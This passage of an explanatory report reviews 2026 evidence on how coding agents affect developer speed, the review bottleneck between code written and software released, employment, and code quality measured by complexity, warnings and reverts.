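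Two trials published in 2026 had contrasting results. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) measured speed as well as understanding in the website experiment mentioned earlier. The students had up to 50 minutes to build a browser game similar to tic-tac-toe, and were randomly assigned either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. Both tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. The researchers had restricted the chatbot so that its users would have to write code themselves, so the agent's advantage over an ordinary chatbot could be smaller.

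Fares and Herbold (2026), in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers*, found no general speedup at a German company that programs industrial robots. On two days, eight weeks apart, four engineers did tasks estimated to take 30 to 60 minutes, some by hand and some with an agent. The agent helped only with a task that required highly repetitive code. The engineers used a specialized programming language and normally checked a robot's movements in a simulation. They missed this visual feedback when they worked with the agent.

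The company's confidentiality rules prohibited cloud models, so the researchers connected Claude Code to GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model that could run on a single local graphics processor. The engineers gave even trivial changes to the agent, which may have slowed them down. Their results improved by the second day, after they had gained experience and the researchers had given the agent the language's reference manual. The study had only four engineers and used a fairly weak model, so it is too limited to show whether agents suit this kind of work.

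METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, randomly assigned participants to use Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing AI model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

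Everyone in the pilot had the same task, so participants couldn't withhold their best ones. But the pilot compares a newer model with an older one, so it doesn't measure how much time either saves over working by hand. The task, making a program faster, also suits agents because its goal is measurable. None of these trials compares a late-2026 agent with no AI on developers' ordinary work.

### What a task timer leaves out

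Completion time does not measure differences in code quality. If a developer spends an hour saved by AI on writing better tests, the task takes just as long as it would have without AI. In METR's first trial, the quality of pull requests looked similar with and without AI, but developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work when they could use it. In the second trial, some developers said that AI changed the quality of their code or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote.

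Some of the work also falls to other people or comes later. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that agents led to longer reviews and a larger share of changes that needed revision across 718 firms. METR's first trial counted the author's corrections after review, but not the reviewer's hours. For a second task, Balepur and colleagues had their students add features to their game without the agent. Those who had used the agent earlier started with better code but did not do much better, and they did worse after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the starting code.

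Work that nobody would have done without AI is the hardest omission to quantify. In a survey for *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026), 44 people described work they had done in the past month only because they had an agent. A quarter of the descriptions were of tasks they would otherwise have put off or handed to someone else, including a problem that would have taken weeks. The survey asked specifically for such work, so the answers don't show how common it is. An experiment limited to tasks developers had already planned would exclude this work. Counting every such task as weeks saved would also be wrong, because the developer would never have spent those weeks.

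METR (2026) illustrates the problem with an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request, so the engineer now produces four documents and eight pull requests a day. The original day's work would take six hours with AI, a productivity gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, which suggests a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies between the two if the engineer divides the day sensibly and judges the effect of AI correctly. If value is the square root of documents multiplied by pull requests, the gain in value is 41%.

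The gap between the gains on old and new work widens as AI gets better at particular tasks. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the same calculation gives a gain of 67% on the old work and 200% on the new. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that people do only because AI has made it quick. Such tasks can make an agent appear to save a huge amount of time while adding little value.

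METR treats its own staff's time savings as a soft upper limit on their gain in productivity. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven employees in January 2026, using a language model to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI. The employees appeared to finish it 1.5 to 13 times as fast. The employee with the highest figure ran more than two agents at once on average. METR's trials may undervalue this way of working because they are designed around one task at a time. But in a check of eight pull requests by one employee, about half of the estimated time without AI was for work that the employee wouldn't have done without it. Epoch AI, a research group that studied work on OpenAI's Codex, also treats its estimate of time saved as an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

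These estimates also cover only the part of the day that people spend with an agent. In METR's example, a researcher codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings, which AI doesn't shorten. Without AI, that day's work would have taken 20 hours instead of eight, so the fourfold speedup in coding becomes a 2.5-fold speedup overall.

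## From code written to software released

Developers who adopt coding agents write far more code, but the amount of software that reaches users grows much less. Two large studies tracked what happened to the extra code after it was written. Demirer and colleagues followed individual developers on GitHub until March 2026, and Chen and Stratton followed hundreds of firms over much the same period. METR assigned tools at random in its trials, but neither of these teams could. In the firms, code review was the main obstacle to getting the extra code released.

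### Output at each stage on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues combined Microsoft's internal records with public code to work out when more than 100,000 developers first used each kind of tool. Anyone who subscribed to Copilot in 2022 had adopted autocomplete, because Copilot then offered no other AI tool. For interactive agents, they looked for the first use of Copilot's agent mode or the first edit to a CLAUDE.md file, which holds a project's instructions for Claude Code. Autonomous agents leave clearer traces, because GitHub's agent opens pull requests from its own account and Codex starts its branch names with "codex/".

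The researchers used a matched event study. They paired each adopter with a developer from one year earlier who had been about as active over the preceding 12 weeks and had opened a pull request on the matching date. They required the pull request because people often try a new tool when they are busy, and a comparison with less busy developers would attribute all the extra output to the tool. They chose developers from a year earlier because many who seemed not to use AI in 2025 were probably using it privately. The estimated effect is the change in the adopter's output minus the change in the other developer's output over the same number of weeks.

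The table shows the estimates for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, as percentage increases over each developer's earlier weekly output.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
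| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

Commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents added and 180% with autonomous agents added. These totals add up estimates from different groups of developers, and the autocomplete group adopted its tool three years before the others. The 30% rise in releases covers only autocomplete and interactive agents, because autonomous agents couldn't publish releases themselves and the researchers couldn't isolate what the agents' code contributed to releases that people published.

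The percentages also give every developer equal weight, however little they wrote before. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more commits. Interactive agents did raise commits more among less active developers, by 217% in the least active quarter and 62% in the most active. The average gain was 109%, but weighting each quarter by its earlier output gives a gain of about 70% in total commits.

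The figure for releases is the least certain. To calculate a percentage change, the researchers had to leave out anyone who hadn't published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, which reduced the Claude Code group from about 17,300 developers to 2,800. This excludes people who published their first software with an agent's help. The result also varies by tool, with releases rising by 29% among Claude Code users but hardly at all among users of Codex or Copilot's interactive agent. A count of releases also doesn't measure what each one contains. A team that publishes monthly will have 12 releases a year however much code it merges, and a team that puts changes straight onto its website may have no numbered releases.

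### Whether the tools caused the increase

Developers chose when to adopt these tools, and some may have done so because they were about to start a big project. To see how much this could distort the results, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages a program with everything it needs to run). Adopters of both became much more active for a few weeks and then fell back. GitHub Pro had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker users remained 23% above their earlier level. Docker may itself save time, so the researchers treat 23% as the most that the timing of adoption could plausibly add to the estimates. Even after this sizeable correction, most of the 109% gain from interactive agents remains.

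The timing of the gains also suggests that the tools caused them. Among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the increase in commits stabilized over the summer of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in November. Initial enthusiasm for the tool would have faded by then. Developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022, when its model stayed the same for months, showed no similar rise. The autocomplete estimate is also consistent with the 26% increase in pull requests that Cui and colleagues found in randomized trials. There is no comparable randomized result for agents on this scale.

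Agents may also write wordier code than people do, which would inflate the number of lines. That could explain part of the steep drop in the gain between lines and commits. But the gain keeps shrinking from commits to pull requests to releases, and wordiness doesn't directly affect the number of any of these. Autocomplete shows the same pattern, even though developers accept or reject each suggestion.

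The study covers only public work on GitHub. According to internal data for November 2025, its method identified about 24% of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent. Those people did 73% of their agent work in public, so the data describe them fairly well. The other three-quarters of users could be quite different, especially if they work at companies with their own review rules.

### How a large gain becomes a small one

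Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain with a model of production in which each stage combines the output of the stage below with effort at that stage. Commits go into a pull request, for example, but someone also has to decide which ones belong together, check that they work and describe them. If an agent supplies more commits and nobody has more time for the rest, the number of pull requests rises by less than the number of commits. The formula for this "pass-through" is:

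gain = [θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

A is the factor by which output from the stage below grows, so A = 2 means it doubles. The gain is the factor by which the next stage's output grows as a result. θ (theta) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly a stage's output depends on output from the stage below. If θ is 0.5, a 1% increase from below raises the stage's output by about 0.5%. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily additional output from below can replace effort at the stage. When σ is above 1, it replaces effort fairly easily. When σ is below 1, the stage needs both, and when σ is close to 0, it needs them in nearly fixed proportions. ρ (rho) is σ rewritten as an exponent.

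Suppose σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3, and θ is 0.5. If output from below doubles, A^ρ is 2^(−3), or 0.125. The expression in brackets is then 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.5625, and raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.21, so the stage's output rises by about 21%. As A grows without limit, A^ρ shrinks to zero and the result approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26, so even an unlimited supply from below would raise the stage's output by only 26%. This ceiling depends heavily on σ. With the same θ, output could at most double if σ were 0.5 and could reach at most eight times its original level if σ were 0.75. There would be no ceiling if σ were 1 or more.

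To estimate θ and σ, the researchers used the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with writing lines. They started from the 228% increase in lines, applied the formula once for each later stage, and looked for the values that came closest to the measured gains. The best fit was θ of about 0.75 and σ of about 0.25. With those values, the formula gives gains of 54% for files (51% measured), 30% for commits (36% measured), 19% for pull requests (11% measured), 13% for projects (14% measured) and 9% for releases (10% measured).

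These values imply that writing code faster could have increased releases very little after 2022. Even if autocomplete had produced unlimited lines of code, the formula would put the rise in releases at only about 9.5%. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so on this model they must do more than write lines. The researchers reach the same conclusion from the middle stages, where interactive agents raised the number of files, commits and pull requests well beyond what the formula predicts from lines alone. Autonomous agents exceeded the prediction most clearly for pull requests, which they create themselves. A tool that helps at a late stage has a greater effect on the final product because fewer stages remain to dilute the gain.

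The model also includes the work of checking an agent's output. In the model, unreviewed output is worth nothing, so the amount of usable work is what the agent produces or what people can check, whichever is smaller. Reviewers who have ten hours and can check three pull requests an hour will get through 30, whether the agent has opened 40 or 400. Better pull requests help because reviewers can check more of them in an hour.

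Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized and don't claim to have measured how software production works. They fitted two numbers to five results and assumed both are the same at every stage. The formula also keeps human effort at each stage fixed, but a developer who saves an hour of writing can spend it on review, which would let more of the gain reach released software. Anything else that shrinks the gains, such as wordy code or a fixed release schedule, would make σ look lower than it is. The formula shows how human work can limit the benefit of fast coding, but its figures for the ceiling are rough.

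### New apps without more users

App store data can be used to check whether more software reaches the public, including software from first-time publishers. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in four stores. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026, but the increase began before agents were common. On Google Play, the number of new apps fell for years to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to around 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

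The new apps did not attract more users in total. For each month's new apps, total ratings on Apple's store and total downloads on Google Play over the first three months stayed roughly level. Total downloads of new Chrome extensions over the same period fell, as they had been doing before agents arrived. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

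These apps may be worse on average, because agents allow people to publish ideas that were never worth months of work. Or they may be just as good but compete for the same limited attention. The data can't separate these explanations. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps have probably not benefited consumers much, even by giving them a better choice of apps. That seems too strong for evidence based on ratings and downloads. A scheduling app that a teacher builds for one school could be very useful to its eight users and still count as a failure by these measures. App stores also exclude websites and companies' internal software, which account for much professional programming.

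### Inside firms

Chen and Stratton studied that professional work with data from Jellyfish, a company whose software shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. The August 2026 version of their paper covers 300 million work events, including code changes, tasks and calendar entries, from about 700,000 workers at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because some took longer over security checks, legal approval and pilot projects. The researchers used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in output at firms that had adopted a tool with the change over the same months at firms that hadn't yet adopted one. The comparison is fair if output in the two groups would have changed in the same way without the tool.

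They estimated the effects of assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, separately from those of agents. After firms adopted assistants, their developers wrote 12% more lines of code and made 9% more commits and 5% more pull requests, but only the increase in commits was statistically significant. Agents had larger effects. Developers wrote 30% more lines and made 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests, and all three increases were significant.

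Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved issues in Jira, a program companies use to track tasks. A team resolves an issue once the work is in use, so the count covers everything up to deployment. Neither assistants nor agents led to a significant increase in resolved issues or in completed projects. For agents, the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Teams might have started to put more work into each issue, which would hide a real gain, so the researchers trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each one. The average predicted time didn't change.

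The 30% increase in lines of code is much smaller than the 741% on GitHub, mostly because the studies measure different things. The GitHub figure describes people who had just started to use an agent, and gives hobbyists who had written very little the same weight as everyone else. The firm figure covers every engineer at a firm that has adopted agents, including those who don't use them. If a third of a firm's engineers use an agent and double their output, the firm's output rises by only a third. GitClear, another company that analyses code, found an even wider gap between code and results. According to *Agentic Code Review*, developers who used AI produced about four times as much code but only around 12% more value by GitClear's measure. GitClear attributes part of that 12% to stronger developers being more likely to use AI.

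Chen and Stratton attribute the missing output to code review, which took longer after firms adopted agents and involved more comments and revisions. According to a French news report, *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, review time rose 49% and requests for revision nearly doubled.

The researchers revised their results on 14 November, using data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) describes the new version in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

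| Effect of adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the sample | 718 | 655 |
| Data until | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved issues | no significant rise | +13.7%, borderline |

The new estimate for resolved issues is slightly above the top of the range given in the August version. The claim that agents produce more code but no more finished work, which many news reports repeated in the autumn, is therefore out of date. About a third of the gain in lines of code now appears to lead to finished work. Better models, more experience with agents or the different set of firms could explain the change. The effect of assistants on resolved issues was still close to zero.

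### More changes or worse drafts

Reviews can slow down because developers submit more changes or because each change needs more correction. If volume were the only problem, changes would wait longer for a reviewer, but reviewers would write about as many comments per change as before and send back about the same share. If the changes had become worse, each review would involve more comments and more rounds of revision, even for a reviewer with no queue.

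The data show signs of both problems. Woodruff reports that in the November version, changes waited 60% longer for a reviewer to start, and reviews took 59% longer. Comments per change rose by 39%. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the earlier version, adds that average pull request size stayed flat while requested changes per pull request nearly doubled. If that is right, reviewers weren't simply dealing with longer changes.

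With 36% more pull requests that each take 59% longer to review, total review time would be about 2.2 times what it was, and the longer reviews would account for somewhat more of the increase than the extra pull requests. This rough calculation treats review time as work, but GitHub records when a reviewer comments or approves, not how long they spend reading. Busy reviewers also take longer to return to a change they have started, so some of the 59% is probably due to volume. The increase in comments and requests for revision is better evidence of worse first drafts, because an overloaded reviewer has no obvious reason to write more of them. On balance, worse first drafts seem to be the main cause of the delay, and the larger number of changes adds to it.

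A draft can take more work to review even if it contains no more bugs. An agent may ignore a team's conventions or solve a problem in a way that nobody on the team would have chosen. The developer may also check the agent's code less thoroughly than their own before submitting it, which leaves the reviewer to do work that the author used to do. Using a model, Chen and Stratton estimate that firms' coding labour fell by 23% while their review labour rose by 43%, which suggests such a shift.

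Their view of quality has changed as the data have grown. When Jellyfish announced a preliminary version of the paper in January, covering 500 companies, it wrote that code quality didn't seem to be suffering. The later versions found worse drafts but no clear decline in the finished code, since the number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents. The day before he read the study, Woodruff had argued that most teams respond to the increase in code by approving it with barely a look. He withdrew the claim because reviewers at the typical firm in the data had become slower and more demanding. He still cautions that companies that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that bug reports in Jira don't measure outages.

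Stricter approval rules are another possible explanation for slow reviews. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that after AI-generated code caused outages, the company required a senior engineer to approve any such code. A junior engineer at a firm in the interviews said that only one person could approve changes to their project and had time to look about once a week, according to Pipeline Mag. Even a change with no faults could wait for days under such a rule. If many firms introduced these rules when they adopted agents, the study's estimate of the agents' effect would include the resulting delay. That could account for much of the longer wait, but it explains the additional comments less well, unless senior engineers are also more demanding reviewers. The rule introduced after the outages was itself a reaction to bad code, and it came up in only one of 21 interviews, so it is unclear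 how common such rules are.

### Who can review the extra code

Firms can't easily solve the problem by hiring more reviewers. In the November data, 83% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code. A newcomer to the online shop's code, for instance, would probably miss the faulty limit on password resets. Woodruff concludes that review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of a system, and that firms can't increase it quickly just by spending more.

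Demirer is more optimistic about reorganizing the work. Interviewed by Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity*, he suggests that firms form smaller teams and move people towards later stages, such as merging changes, publishing releases and maintaining products. AI could also take over routine approvals and other paperwork that requires little knowledge of the firm. The two views are compatible if the people who move to review previously wrote the code by hand, because they already know it. It is less clear where the next reviewers who know the code would come from.

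About 79% of the firms in the November data had adopted an AI reviewer, but people still did most of the reviewing and wrote most of the comments. So the long reviews occurred at firms that mostly had these tools already. This doesn't prove that AI reviewers fail to save time, because reviews might have taken even longer without them. An AI reviewer that finds real faults in a poor draft can also add comments and revisions before a person approves it. More than one in five reviews on GitHub now involves an agent, according to the company's figures in *Agentic Code Review*.

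Some open-source projects accept fewer changes instead. *the final bottleneck*, a developer's essay from February 2026, describes how the project Pi automatically closes pull requests from anyone who isn't on a list of trusted contributors, and sometimes temporarily stops taking outside contributions. This protects the maintainers' time but shuts out newcomers whose changes might have been good. A company has less use for such a policy, since it pays its own developers to submit changes.

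### Jobs

If agents let developers write more code, a firm could produce the same software with fewer people, or more software with the same number. So far, Chen and Stratton find no significant effect on employment. In the August version, the estimated effect on total employment after a firm adopts agents is close to zero, and the data rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. The estimate for engineers is also near zero but much less precise, so a fall of up to 13.8% remains possible.

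These limits still leave room for sizeable cuts. If engineers make up a tenth of a firm's staff, laying off a fifth of them would reduce total employment by 2%, which is within the margin. The narrower measure is also compatible with a 10% cut in engineering jobs. The employment data end in March 2026, and firms usually take longer to change their headcount than to subscribe to a new tool. The result is good evidence that agents had not caused mass layoffs by then, but it provides little evidence about smaller changes or the kinds of engineers that firms hire.

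Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives across the economy and found that companies as a whole expected AI to cause a small decline in jobs in the near term. Larger companies were more inclined to cut routine clerical work, and smaller ones to add technical staff. If review remains the main limit on software output, firms have a reason to keep the engineers who know their code, even when they need fewer people to write it.

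### How long the limit might last

The weak results for finished software could be temporary. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that American manufacturers who adopted AI for industrial uses first lost productivity and gained later, a pattern economists call a J-curve. The early losses came from the cost of rearranging production and were concentrated in older businesses. Software firms may be following a similar pattern as they work out how to specify, test and review what agents produce. Baslandze and colleagues likewise found that executives reported gains from AI that had not yet fully appeared in revenue, and thought a delay was the likely reason.

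Resolved issues increased between the August and November versions of Chen and Stratton's paper, as one would expect if firms were adjusting. The manufacturing evidence is only an analogy, though, since it comes from 2017 and 2021 and mostly concerns technology quite unlike a coding agent. A delay in adjusting also can't fully explain the gap between commits and releases. Demirer and colleagues found that releases rose far less than commits even for autocomplete, which requires hardly any reorganization.

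Better models could ease the review bottleneck faster than reorganization does. Even the most recent firm data end in August 2026 and mostly cover work done with weaker models than those now in use. If agents' drafts needed no more correction than a colleague's, reviews would probably return to about their earlier length. Reviewers would still face at least a third more changes than before, and probably many more, because better models also encourage people to submit more. Review would stop being a serious limit only if people no longer had to read most changes or could check them much faster.

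Chen and Stratton simulated both possibilities over five years. If review continues at its current pace, their model predicts that software output will rise by 58% by 2031 and then level off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, the model predicts a rise of 341%. Five-year forecasts in this field deserve little confidence, but the gap between the two figures shows how much firms could gain from faster review, and how much pressure they may feel to skip it.

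*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of the respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest obstacle to delivering software, and 47% said their organizations relied on coding agents to review code that those same agents had written. Only 14% said their organizations had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey and has an interest in the finding that review is the main problem. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that product managers used to filter ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineering time was expensive. Now that anyone can turn an idea into code, reviewers also have to decide whether a change should exist.

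That decision requires knowledge of the product and its users, which an agent reviewing its own code may not have. Woodruff notes that the time to approval falls both when a firm makes its reviews more efficient and when it stops doing them properly. A manager who looks only at that number can't tell which has happened, and may find out months later from faults that reach users.

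## Quality of agent-written code in real projects

Projects that adopted coding agents in 2024 and 2025 ended up with more complex code than similar projects that didn't. But a researcher who tracked individual changes for 90 days after they were merged found that teams reverted changes from most agents about as often as changes from people, and changes from OpenAI's Codex only half as often. Both findings can be true because a codebase can become harder to understand without any single change being bad enough to revert. Almost all of the evidence predates December 2025, when Karpathy thinks agents began to work reliably, so today's agents may do better.

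### What the measures capture

Chen and Stratton judged quality inside firms by bug reports, which cover only the faults that somebody noticed. Studies of public projects mostly inspect the code with a static analysis program such as SonarQube, which gives a warning wherever the code breaks one of its rules, for instance by containing a password. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) treats the number of warnings as an estimate of how much there is to check, because some are false alarms. A low number also doesn't prove that the code works. For example, the password-reset limit that kept a separate count on each of the online shop's four servers probably wouldn't have triggered a warning.

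SonarQube also calculates cognitive complexity, a score of how hard the control flow of code is to follow. Suppose the shop allows its staff 20 password resets an hour and its customers five, and never sends any to blocked addresses. Here are two versions of the check in Python:

```python
# Version A
def may_send(count, blocked, staff):
    if blocked:                      # +1
        return False
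    limit = 20 if staff else 5       # +1
    return count < limit

# Version B
def may_send(count, blocked, staff):
    if not blocked:                  # +1
        if staff:                    # +2
            if count < 20:           # +3
                return True
            else:                    # +1
                return False
        else:                        # +1
            if count < 5:            # +3
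                return True
            else:                    # +1
                return False
    else:                            # +1
        return False
```

Both versions return the same answer for every input, so they pass the same tests. Each `if` adds one point to a version's score, plus another for every level of nesting around it, and each `else` adds one. Version A scores 2 and version B scores 13. To give wholesale customers a limit of ten, a developer using version A only has to change how it chooses the limit, while one using version B has to work out where the new case belongs among its branches.

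The score measures only control flow, so version A would still score 2 if its variables had misleading names. A project's total score also rises as it gains ordinary functions, even if each is simple. He and colleagues add that the measure was designed for code written by people and may not suit code that machines write and check.

Duplicated code is a problem because a developer who fixes a fault in one copy can overlook the others. SonarQube usually counts a block as duplicated only if it matches another block for at least ten statements in a row or 100 tokens (the small units that make up code). If an agent wrote a second login limiter with different code instead of reusing the shop's existing one, it would add no duplication by this measure.

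Other measures depend on what people do with the code after the merge. A revert is a commit that undoes an earlier change, usually because someone thought the project was better off without it. But teams also revert sound changes, for example when they postpone a launch, and they often fix bad ones with a new commit instead. Researchers can catch some of those fixes by counting how often developers edit the same code again within a few weeks or months. That count also includes planned follow-up work, and it is lowest for code that nobody uses or that developers are afraid to change.

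### Projects before and after agents

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on autonomous agents. It compares public GitHub projects before and after they adopted one. The projects came from AIDev, a collection of pull requests opened by coding agents such as Codex, Devin and Claude Code. The researchers counted a project as an adopter from the month of its first agent-written pull request, and most projects adopted between April and June 2025. To exclude toy projects and brief experiments, they required at least ten stars (bookmarks from GitHub users) and at least ten pull requests from agents.

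The projects that adopted agents fall into two groups. In 401 of them, agents were the first AI tool to leave a visible trace. The other 167 already contained settings files for an AI code editor or assistant, such as Cursor or Copilot. Projects in the first group weren't necessarily new to AI, because a developer who pastes code from ChatGPT leaves no such file.

For each adopter, the researchers looked for up to three similar projects that hadn't adopted an agent. They matched projects that had the same main programming language and a similar estimated chance of adopting an agent, and also matched on whether projects already used an AI editor. They estimated the chance of adoption from each project's age and monthly activity, including pull requests, issues and active users. This produced 606 comparison projects for the first group and 92 for the second. The researchers then used difference-in-differences,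 as Chen and Stratton did with firms, to estimate how far adopters departed from the level expected without an agent.

He and colleagues earlier used nearly the same method to study Cursor. They compared 806 projects that added a Cursor settings file, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 that didn't. Cursor was then shifting from a tool for editing several files at once to a full interactive agent. The table shows both sets of results. Brackets mark estimates that could easily be due to chance.

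| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agents, no earlier AI tool visible | Agents, AI editor already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | (+3%) | +36% | (+4%) |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | (+1%) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | (+17%) |
| Cognitive complexity | +42% | +35% | +35% |
| Duplicated lines | (+7%) | (+8%) | (−7%) |

Agents produced a lasting increase in output only in projects with no visible sign of an earlier AI tool. Commits in those projects more than doubled in the month of adoption, and added lines were still well above the expected level six months later. In projects that already used an AI editor, commits rose by about a quarter for two months. By the sixth month, commits were 24% below the expected level and added lines were 45% below.

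Agarwal and colleagues think that teams with an AI editor had already gained most of the available speed, and that sorting and reviewing agents' changes then held them back. The typical project with an AI editor also had more stars (367, compared with 68 in the other group) and more pull requests (693, compared with 122). Larger, busier projects may merge agents' work more cautiously whether or not they have used AI before.

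Complexity increased in both groups. In projects with no earlier AI tool, it was 21% above the expected level in the month of adoption and about 49% above it five months later. Another version of the paper reports an average increase of 39% across the two groups, but the estimates for projects with no earlier AI tool are more reliable because that group has more projects and more comparisons.

The evidence is weaker for projects with an AI editor. Their complexity was already above the expected level two months before the first agent-written pull request, so agents can't have caused all of the difference. The researchers consider such early differences too isolated to invalidate the comparison, but some of the 35% difference may come from the AI editors or from whatever the projects were building at the time. Comment density also rose 19% in these projects, which may make the code easier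 to read but doesn't simplify its structure.

### More code or more complicated code

A project that grows faster accumulates more warnings even if its code is no worse. For example, if a project has one warning per 100 lines and grows from 100,000 to 130,000 lines at the same rate of warnings, its total rises from 1,000 to 1,300. He et al. tried to separate this effect using a second model of each project's monthly size, development speed and quality. After accounting for growth, they found no clear effect of Cursor on warnings, and the estimated increase in complexity fell from 42% to about 9%.

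They conclude that Cursor users accumulated warnings at about the same rate as others who added code as quickly, but that their code was somewhat more complex. The 42% estimate had also adjusted for lines of code, though more simply, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the choice of model and is less certain than the existence of extra complexity.

Agarwal and colleagues used only the simpler kind of statistical model to study agents, so code growth could explain much of the increase seen in projects where output rose sharply. Growth is a less likely explanation in projects that already used an AI editor, because they added hardly any more lines than expected. The code in those projects seems to have become more complex for its size, but complexity rose early, which makes it hard to attribute the change to agents.

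Projects added three to five times as many lines in their first month with Cursor, but the gain was gone after two months. The second model links higher complexity and more warnings to slower work in the following month, so Cursor's effect on the code may partly explain why the gain faded. But He and colleagues estimate that complexity would have to increase about threefold to cancel the gain in speed, far more than it did. They suspect that many developers also became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Output remained higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings, and so presumably still using the tool.

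The researchers checked whether their results came from projects where someone had tried Cursor once and then stopped using it. Warnings and complexity increased more in projects where Cursor's users wrote most of the code, as one would expect if the tool caused the increases. But all the projects were open-source, where people can merge code with little review. Companies with stricter checks might accumulate fewer problems, and they might also keep using a tool that volunteers would abandon.

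### Changes followed for 90 days

Whole-project figures don't show who wrote the complicated code. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) looked instead at 37,623 individual pull requests opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in 2,807 GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars. Five agents opened 33,596 of them, and people opened the other 4,027. Kraishan followed 26,283 merged changes for 90 days, looking for commits whose messages indicated a revert.

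| Author | Pull requests merged | Merged changes followed | Reverted within 90 days | Odds compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% | 17,756 | 6.1% | 0.50 |
| Claude Code | 59% | 267 | 10.5% | 0.90 |
| Cursor | 65% | 946 | 11.4% | 1.00 |
| People | 76% | 3,035 | 11.5% | – |
| Copilot | 43% | 2,094 | 12.5% | 1.10 |
| Devin | 54% | 2,185 | 14.5% | 1.31 |

The odds of a change being reverted are the number of reverted changes divided by the number that stayed. They are 0.065 for Codex (6.1 to 93.9) and 0.13 for people (11.5 to 88.5), a ratio of 0.50. Only Codex and Devin differ clearly from people. Claude Code's sample has only 267 changes, so its true odds could be anywhere from 40% lower than people's to 36% higher.

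The figures don't show that Codex writes better code than people do, because many of the Codex changes come from projects with no human changes in the sample. Kraishan drew the human pull requests from 810 repositories that also had agent-written ones. Only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from those repositories, but the comparison includes 17,756 from Codex alone. If the other projects rarely revert changes, Codex will look better than it is.

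Reviewers had also filtered the changes before the 90 days began. More than half of Copilot's pull requests were never merged, so the 12.5% revert rate applies only to those that reviewers accepted. A project that merged agents' work without review could have a much higher rate. Reviewers screened people's work too, but rejected a smaller share of it.

The revert counts are also rough. Kraishan took the file that each pull request had changed most and looked for later revert commits that touched it. In a busy file, such a commit may undo somebody else's work, which could help explain why the rate for people is as high as 11.5%. The method also misses bad changes that a developer rewrote without calling it a revert.

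To measure later editing, Kraishan counted the later commits to the same file over the 90 days and divided them by the number of lines in the original change. Claude Code had by far the lowest median, at 0.5 commits per 100 changed lines compared with 5.3 for people. But its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for a person's. Three later commits would give a rate of 0.6 for the larger change and 5.8 for the smaller one, so most of the gap could come from dividing by the size of the change. Without that division, Claude Code's files had slightly fewer later commits than people's, Codex's had slightly more, and Copilot's had the fewest.

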